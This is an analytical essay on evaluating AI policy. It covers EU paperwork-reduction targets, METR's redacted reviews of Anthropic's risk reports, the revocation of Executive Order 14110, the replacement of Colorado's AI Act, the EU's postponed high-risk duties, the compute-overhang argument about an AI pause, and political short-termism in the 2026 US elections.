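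*Evaluating criminal justice reforms* warns evaluators that policymakers' actual goals may differ from the goals that seem self-evident from legal documents. For instance, a legislator who voted for a weak AI transparency law mainly to head off a stronger one would be satisfied whatever the disclosures contained. An evaluator who studied only the disclosures would be judging the law by a goal that this legislator never had. The paper draws on Eugene Bardach's 1977 study of mental health policy in California, which found that the people implementing a policy often adapt it to their own needs. Bardach advised policymakers to anticipate these responses and plan for them.

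### The EU's targets for cutting paperwork

When aims compete, the one that officials can count has an advantage. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has promised to cut the cost of paperwork such as reports and records by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by the end of its term in 2029. It estimates that these administrative burdens cost businesses about €150 billion a year, so the 25% target is worth €37.5 billion a year. The Commission set no matching target for the harm that its rules should prevent.

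The usual way to estimate these burdens, the Standard Cost Model, is simple:

yearly burden = hours per task × hourly cost × number of businesses × times per year

Suppose a law requires 2,000 companies to record faults in their AI systems, and each spends 50 hours a year on this at €40 an hour. The total burden is €4 million a year. If legislators abolish the requirement, officials can count all of that towards the target. But if the records had also helped regulators catch faults that would have cost the public €6 million a year, Europeans as a whole are €2 million a year worse off, even though the official figure shows only the saving.

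The real benefits could be much smaller than in this example. Some EU rules require the same information twice, and nobody loses much when legislators remove the duplicate. But cutting a useless form counts as much under the formula as cutting a useful one.

An impact assessment should help to tell them apart. It compares the costs and benefits of several options before the Commission proposes a law. The Commission's own rules normally require one for proposals with significant effects, and a separate board reviews its quality. The Commission prepared one for the original AI Act in 2021, but not for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it proposed in November 2025 and which, among other things, delayed some of the Act's duties. It published a staff working document instead, as it had in February 2025 for an omnibus that cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply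 chains.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised this way of working in November 2025. She examined how the Commission prepared three proposals it considered urgent, including the sustainability omnibus. She found procedural shortcomings that together amounted to maladministration, and asked the Commission to apply its rules on evidence and consultation more consistently. Her inquiry did not cover the AI proposal, so it doesn't show that the Commission broke its rules there.

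Skipping the assessment makes later evaluation harder. An evaluator in 2029 can compare the promised savings with the actual ones, but may find no official forecast of what the public would lose. Governments also skip this step when they add rules. The EU adopted some of its most important AI rules, the Act's detailed duties for general-purpose models, without a full impact assessment, because legislators added them after the 2021 assessment, when ChatGPT had become popular.

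### Who holds the evidence

Frontier AI companies hold most of the evidence needed to evaluate them. They can decide what to measure, which outsiders may see the results, and how much those outsiders may publish.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for example, relied partly on a survey of how its own staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It had concerns about the sample size, the questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and its own earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately. The section also relied on internal tests and monitoring, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the public report only summarised the results.

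The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have since varied. METR (2026) took no payment for its September review of a new model, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. METR had much more access for the November assessment of how far AI was speeding up research, though Anthropic also removed more material than before.

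| METR's 2026 work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| September, a new Claude model | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and the model itself for ten working days | Could review and edit the text |
| October, risks from misaligned models | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| November, acceleration of research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

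According to METR, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the internal data for the November assessment included training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further acceleration. Readers therefore can't check how METR concluded that there was no obvious bottleneck.

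Anthropic said it redacted the material because publishing it could speed up other developers. That is a better reason than most companies have for secrecy, since a faster way to build AI could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the same information is commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or for profit.

METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secrets. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than job applicants in New York can learn about an employer that has posted no audit.

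A company's choice of words can matter as much as its redactions. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast, which a reader might have taken to mean 1.3 times as fast. The company was less certain in the private version, according to the consultant Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

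This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for such acceleration, and the company is the first to judge whether it has reached them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

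On 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that the committee would keep the material confidential, so reasons not to publish it did not justify withholding it from the committee, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

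Byrne's request seems reasonable, since a few MPs reading a report in private would be unlikely to help a rival developer unless someone leaked it. But the MPs would need technical advisers, because even METR's specialists were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. And the MPs would still be checking only what Anthropic had shown METR.

Pritchett's logic applies here too. Anthropic voluntarily allowed METR to assess it, which led to uncomfortable headlines and a demand from Parliament. A company that had never allowed such an assessment would have had no redactions to explain. If politicians question only the companies that allow assessments, other companies will learn to refuse them.

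Companies can also choose whether some tests happen. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Later that month, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) asked whether companies should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing, or whether the law should require it. A legal requirement would remove the option of refusing, as compulsory evaluation does for the head of Pritchett's programme. Its value would still depend on whether the testers could see the company's internal data and publish their findings.

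### Who should rank the aims?

Politicians should not leave the choice of metrics to independent experts, because it involves deciding whether cheaper compliance matters more than fewer biased decisions. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should make that decision, and evaluators have no special authority to make it. A panel of safety researchers would probably rank the aims differently from a panel of small-business owners, and neither would necessarily agree with the public.

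The European Commission is entitled to make lower costs for business a priority, but politicians have a much weaker claim to control the evidence about what happened. Voters can judge that priority properly only if they know what was given up to lower those costs, a question of fact that an independent evaluator can at least try to answer.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, try to analyse AI policy proposals without ranking policy aims. Their tool scores a proposal's text on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They based the scoring rules on experts' views and computer analysis of policy documents. The tool shows which aims a proposal emphasises without recommending for or against it, so legislators can compare those priorities with their own.

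In a simplified example with two of the attributes, Bill A scores 8 out of 10 for safety and 3 for industrial policy, while Bill B scores 4 and 8. Which bill comes out ahead depends on how the two attributes are ranked.

| Weight on safety / industrial policy | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 40% / 60% | 5.0 | 6.4 |

Bill A has the higher combined score with the first set of weights, and Bill B with the second. Two legislators could accept every individual score and still prefer different bills. If an analyst published only the combined score, the choice of weights would look like a technical detail.

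Carvão and colleagues argue that every framework, including their own, involves value judgements about what to measure and how to present it, and that the remedy is to make those judgements visible. They left the environment and intellectual property out of their tool's five attributes, for example, though they mention both as possible aims of AI policy. They also worry about legislators who ask commercial language models to score bills, because the answers vary between models and prompts and the assumptions behind them are rarely visible.

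The tool also doesn't try to measure whether a policy works. A bill could score highly for safety because its text is almost entirely about safety, even if the bill wouldn't make anyone safer.

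## What happens when an AI policy is withdrawn?

A government can repeal, suspend or postpone a policy without undoing what it changed. Companies may keep running a test they have already built, and an agency may keep the specialists it hired. Sometimes a rule stays in law but officials stop enforcing it and companies stop complying. An evaluator therefore has to check separately whether the rule is still in force and whether its effects have lasted.

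In one example from road safety, a rule's effects seem to have ended when the rule did. In 2000 Florida began to let insured motorcyclists aged 21 and over ride without helmets. Ulmer and Northrup (2005), in *Evaluation of the Repeal of the All-Rider Motorcycle Helmet Law in Florida*, counted 933 motorcyclists killed from 2001 to 2003, 81% more than the 515 killed from 1997 to 1999. Part of the rise came from an increase in the number of motorcycles on the road. Ulmer and Northrup could study the repeal because the law had applied for years and the state already counted deaths. The AI policies that governments have withdrawn so far had been in force only briefly or not at all, and nobody was counting the harm they were meant to prevent.

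### Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) reported to Congress. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. It accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but did not assess what the AI order had achieved. Three days later, another order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

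The main duty that ended was reporting. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. The duty had applied for about a year. Companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything from them that they wouldn't otherwise have known.

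Much of the rest survived in some form. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute just after Biden signed the order. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its focus to national security and American competitiveness. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, continued to work with it. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers and their lists of AI uses. They still had to test high-impact systems before using them, but the administration no longer required them to notify people or let them opt out.

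The revocation also did not formally undo the pledges that companies had made to the White House in 2023, though the administration that had asked for them was now out of office. The pledges were never part of the order, and the companies had said they would keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Suppose developers were testing their models as thoroughly in 2026 as in 2024. The order might never have affected their testing, or it might have started a practice that they continued after it was withdrawn. By 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also gave the largest developers reasons to test. Without records of what each company did before, during and after the order, an evaluator can't tell these explanations apart.

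### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado replaced its AI Act before anyone had enforced it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the act, with duties due to begin on 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a delay to 30 June 2026 |
| 9 April 2026 | Elon Musk's company xAI sues to stop the act |
| 27 April 2026 | A federal court pauses enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces the act with duties that begin on 1 January 2027 |

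The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note, *SB 25B-004*, gives the date of the delay, and the text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* gives the new deadline. *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that legislators wanted to change the act itself but couldn't agree how, so they gave themselves until the 2026 session.

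xAI's lawsuit then added pressure. The US Justice Department moved to join xAI's side on 24 April, the first time it had joined a challenge to a state AI law, according to the National Law Review. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in asking the court for a pause. According to their motion, quoted by StateScoop, he did not intend to enforce the act, or any replacement, until he had finished writing rules for it. The order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, shielded companies from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction.

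Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May and passed it in less than two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said "Everybody lost and everybody won" in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). He also said that the bill gave consumers less protection than he would have liked. His co-sponsor, Senator James Coleman, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

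The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It also drops the most expensive paperwork, including risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments, according to Chambers and Partners' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role, and the person can ask the company to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Discrimination remains illegal under older state laws, and a company can't excuse it by blaming the tool.

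Accounts differ on whether the 2024 act ever took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, the signed text means that the old duties began on 30 June 2026 and remain law until the end of the year, though nobody is enforcing them. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the act "never implemented", which is right in practice. An evaluator who used the statutory dates would be studying six months in which companies had little reason to comply.

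The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked Colorado to delay even the January date, until at least twelve months after the state publishes the final rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the state hasn't estimated what the rules would cost businesses. Weiser's department has said only that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

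Legislators gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need two fifths of one full-time employee. They also ordered the attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, how many cases the state has brought and how often companies fixed a violation after a warning. This requirement expires on 1 January 2030, so there will be only two reports, and neither has to cover whether discrimination has changed.

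### The EU's postponed duties

The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
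| Systems built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission proposed a more flexible delay in its November 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Member governments and the European Parliament made those dates fixed instead. Companies gained certainty, but the duties will now begin in December 2027 even if the standards are ready much earlier or still aren't ready.

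The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late preparation as the reason. European standards bodies were behind schedule, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies and the systems for checking products. These delays made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, added in its announcement that the change would make Europe more competitive.

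Industry had asked for the delay. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, warned of a "compliance cliff" if the duties began without standards. It wanted legislators to postpone the duties quickly, then assess whether the Act works in practice before changing its substance. The case for postponement is strong, since a company can hardly build a product to a standard that doesn't exist. But the assessment would be difficult, because nobody can observe how a duty works in practice before it applies.

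The amending law states that it does not reduce the level of protection that the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true from 2028 onwards, but people lose any protection the duties would have given them in their first 16 months. The delay does the public no harm if the duties would have prevented none in that period because companies couldn't yet comply with them. The law contains no estimate of how much harm the duties would have prevented.

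The withdrawal was partial. According to an unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans, covering AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

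### Laws that nobody gets to test

Neither Colorado nor the EU could have acted on evidence that its duties had failed to reduce harm, because the duties had not applied. But organisations did incur costs in preparing for them. Chambers and Partners describes the Colorado replacement as a reprieve for organisations that had been getting ready for June 2026, some of which will already have paid lawyers and consultants.

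If 2,000 companies had each spent $30,000 preparing for the law, for example, a survey after the repeal could find a cost of $60 million and no benefit. That figure would measure the cost of passing a law and then withdrawing it. It would provide very little evidence about whether the law would have been worth keeping, although opponents of AI regulation could quote it accurately. Some of the money might not be wasted, since a company that has listed its automated tools can use the list to comply with the replacement law.

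Delays also encourage companies to put off preparing. A company that prepared for Colorado's first deadline spent more than a competitor that did nothing, and gained no legal advantage. Both will probably prepare later next time. Evaluators would then have a cleaner baseline, because fewer companies would change their behaviour before the law took effect, but more companies would be unready when it did.

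Withdrawals can also create selection bias. If legislators tend to withdraw demanding laws before they apply and keep the ones that companies find easy to follow, evaluators will mostly study mild laws. They might find small effects and conclude that AI regulation does little, when the laws most likely to have large effects never applied. Rules already in force can also change too quickly for anyone to measure their effects, as with the chip export controls, which officials have repeatedly tightened and loosened.

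A postponement helps evaluators in one way, by giving them more time to collect baseline data. Researchers have until December 2027 to measure, for instance, how often European hiring tools reject qualified applicants from different groups. This baseline would be imperfect, because some companies will already have changed their tools for the old deadline, but measuring before the duties begin would still be much better than starting afterwards.

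### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override many state AI laws at once, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had supported it, while 40 attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that favours stronger rules.

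President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's act as excessive. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the threat of a lawsuit can influence legislators. Colorado had been struggling to rewrite its act since 2024, so federal pressure was probably only one reason for the repeal.

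Two drafts from 2026 would override state AI laws and add new federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released one in June that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. That wording seems to cover California's SB 53, but it might not cover Colorado's new law, because that law concerns how companies use automated tools.

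Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were negotiating a stronger version in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so state laws remain in force unless a court or the state itself suspends them.

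A national law could protect more people than separate state laws, and would spare companies from following many sets of rules. It would also make evaluation harder, because researchers could no longer compare states that have, for example, a law on hiring software with states that don't. They would lose less when studying rules for the largest AI developers, which tend to apply the same safeguards everywhere. If Congress overrides state laws, it could require states to hand over their incident reports and enforcement records, so that researchers could compare the years before and after the change.

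### Would AI progress rebound after a pause?

Ending a policy can also bring back the risk it reduced, sometimes suddenly. In AI, people worry about this rebound mostly in the case of a pause on training more capable models. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers didn't stop, so there is no pause to study and the debate depends on projections.

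In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) made the best-known case against pausing AI development. She argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause while developers were forbidden to use them fully. When the pause ended, developers could apply this stock of unused improvements, called an overhang, all at once.

The size of the overhang depends mainly on what happens to research. Effective compute is a way of combining hardware and algorithms in one number, by counting a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equal to a doubling of computing power:

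effective compute = budget × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a government stops developers from training anything more capable than today's models for three years. Chips meanwhile improve 1.4 times a year per dollar. If algorithmic research also stops, then after three years the same budget buys:

1.4^3 ≈ 2.7 times as much effective compute

If research continues, and algorithms improve at the recent estimate of sixfold a year, it buys:

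(1.4 × 6)^3 ≈ 590 times as much

| Yearly improvement in algorithms during the cap | Effective compute for the same budget afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times |
| Twofold | 22 times |
| Threefold | 74 times |
| Sixfold | 590 times |

If training compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year. At that rate, the 590-fold increase equals about two years of normal progress, and the 2.7-fold increase equals less than four months. Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the cap, because three years of normal growth multiplies effective compute by almost 14,000. They could close the remaining gap only by spending more.

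A pause is therefore unlikely to lead to more capable AI than there would have been by the same date without one. Belrose is concerned about the speed of progress. When models improve in small steps, researchers can find what goes wrong with one model before they build a much stronger one. If two years of progress happened in a few months, researchers and regulators would have less time to do that.

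The calculation also assumes that the cap limits capability. If it instead limited the number of training operations, developers could use better algorithms within it from the start. Over three years, their effective compute would grow 216-fold under the cap, and lifting it would then add only the 2.7-fold gain from hardware, if budgets stayed the same. The overhang would be much smaller because the cap would have limited capability much less.

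One reply to Belrose is that bottlenecks would make the jump smaller and slower, because algorithms might not improve sixfold a year if nobody could try them on large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides some support for this. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations on small models and reviewed the literature on others, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

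A cap that limited researchers to small models could slow progress, because they might overlook a method whose benefits appear only at scale. But if they did find one, its full benefit would arrive when the cap ended. Other bottlenecks would more clearly slow the catch-up that followed. Large training runs take months, and engineers would have to relearn how to keep them stable. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, although demand from people using existing models would keep much of the chip industry busy.

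The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed that developers spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Belrose doubted that this would achieve much, because she thought alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, had gone badly when researchers had no capable models to experiment on. Her objection is weaker against a pause now than against one in 2023, because researchers could spend three years studying models far stronger than GPT-4. But nobody knows whether what they learned would hold for models trained with up to 590 times the effective compute.

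Regulators could also lift a cap gradually. Four increases of about fivefold each would release the whole 590-fold gain, with time for safety tests after each. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits on pretraining loss has a similar logic. But companies would know how much they stood to gain from skipping the remaining steps, and would lobby hardest when the overhang was largest.

A more direct remedy is to restrict the research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limiting both the size of training runs and dangerous AI research. If this worked, the overhang would be closer to 2.7 times than to 590. But a few researchers with a new idea are much harder for inspectors to detect than a large computing cluster, which can be found by its power use and its chips.

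Gradual release also requires the government to still support the policy when it ends. Executive Order 14110 ended in a single day, along with dozens of unrelated orders, because the presidency changed hands. If a cap on training ended the same way, it would release its whole overhang at once, even if its designers had scheduled a gradual release.

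## How do short political horizons affect AI law?

A law that prevents harm is hard to sell to voters because companies or taxpayers pay for it now, while the benefit is harm that doesn't happen. If that harm would have come years later, the benefit falls in a successor's term. A politician who wants to be re-elected may therefore prefer policies that show results before the next election, a tendency known as political short-termism.

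### Disaster relief wins votes and preparedness doesn't

The best-known evidence of short-termism comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared how US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each received in the three years before each election. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. The regression controlled for permanent differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and each county's previous vote.

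Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but the researchers detected no such reward for spending on preparedness. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, that works out to one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

They also estimated what preparedness was worth. Spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next term by about $49.4 million:

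$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one term

Each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 when later terms are also counted. These figures are rough, and the margin of error on the one-term estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13. The next project would also probably save less than the average past one. But the government was spending $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

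Healy and Malhotra's tests count against short memories as the reason voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending over three years. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason isn't just that a successor got the credit. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it was spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending was also for shared purposes, the data can't show whether voters undervalue prevention or just prefer direct payments. An AI safety law would have the same problem either way, because it pays nothing directly to individuals.

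Voters sometimes want prevention after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, so the real drop was probably smaller. A serious AI accident might likewise give legislators a year or two of voter support for strict rules.

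### When governments plan ahead

Governments sometimes accept costs now for benefits decades later. Canada, for example, raised pension contributions in the late 1990s, long before most baby boomers retired. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and identified three conditions for such decisions. Politicians must feel confident enough that the policy won't lose them the next election, expect it to benefit society in the long run, and have institutions that let them impose the cost even if organised groups object.

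AI policy has the most trouble meeting the second condition. Nobody can tell a legislator what an AI safety rule would prevent as reliably as actuaries can forecast pension costs from records of births and deaths.

Term limits provide a way to test how much re-election matters. John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) compared state environmental spending under US governors who could run again and governors who had reached their term limit. Those who could run again spent more than term-limited governors in states where environmental groups had many members, and less in states where they had few. Few people choose a governor mainly for environmental policy, so the study suggests that on such issues elections push politicians towards whatever a committed minority wants, which could be more prevention or less.

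Gavin Newsom and Jared Polis made important decisions on AI in their final terms as governor, when term limits kept them from seeking re-election. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 and signed the milder SB 53. Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, its postponement and its replacement. A wish to be re-elected as governor can't explain any of these decisions, though either man may have been thinking about another office.

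### Are the risks of AI too distant for politicians?

Short-termism best explains inaction on harms that are decades away. Some people expect serious harm from AI within a few years, which is soon enough to affect politicians now in office. Take the earlier example of a law that halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%:

| Period | Chance of a catastrophe without the law | With the law |
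|---|---|---|
| Two years (a term in the House) | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Six years (a term in the Senate) | 11.4% | 5.9% |

A senator who believed these numbers would have a selfish reason to vote for the law, since it would prevent about half of the catastrophes that might otherwise happen before the next election. If senators still oppose such laws, short horizons may not be the reason.

Legislators may fail to act because they don't believe the risk estimates. A senator who thinks the annual risk is 0.01% has little reason to act, however far ahead he or she looks. Lobbying may also play a part. It narrowed New York's law on hiring software, and California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 after the industry objected. Competition between countries could also explain inaction. Suppose a rule costs a country's AI companies $10 billion and prevents $30 billion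 of expected harm worldwide, but only a fifth of that harm would have happened at home. Even a government that planned a century ahead would see a benefit of only $6 billion for a cost of $10 billion, so it would have little reason to pass the rule without an agreement with other countries.

It is also unclear whether voters would punish a politician for failing to prevent a catastrophe. In Healy and Malhotra's data, disaster damage had no significant effect on the vote for the president's party. Voters might be less forgiving of a disaster that a proposed law would have stopped, but there are no AI cases to test this against.

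Short horizons seem to have affected when AI laws impose their costs. Colorado's legislators set their act's duties to begin almost 21 months after the governor signed it, and the EU gave companies two years to prepare for most of its high-risk duties. Politicians could take credit at the signing, before companies faced most of the cost. As each deadline approached, legislators postponed it. But companies need time to prepare, and the EU's technical standards weren't ready, so a far-sighted government might have made the same choices.

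### AI in the 2026 US elections

Americans are worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. But AI seems to have decided few people's votes in November. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The same respondents ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

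When many people care about an issue but few vote on it, committed minorities and donors can influence policy, as in List and Sturm's study. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, were active on AI. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

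More than a quarter of that money went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. The race may still have influenced other politicians, because state legislators now know that sponsoring an AI law could attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising, though also millions in support.

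Both networks were more cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Many other Republicans lost that night too, so AI may not have decided the race.

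A super PAC's win rate is also a poor measure of its influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, the writer Molly White (2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It could truthfully advertise a success rate of about 92%, mostly because it supported people who would have won anyway.

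Voters acted much more decisively on data centres, which they can see and which may affect their electricity bills. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. The ballot measures probably arose where opposition was already strong, so their results overstate opposition nationally. Somebody who votes against a data centre because of its noise may not care whether an AI company publishes its safety tests.

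### How long do laws last?

Voters' inattention can help a law survive once it passes. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. He used regression discontinuity, comparing policies just above and just below the share of votes needed to pass.

A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The gap was also over 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. If the gap stayed at least that large throughout the first 40 years, narrowly winning a referendum gave a policy, on average, at least 16 more years in force over that period (0.4 × 40).

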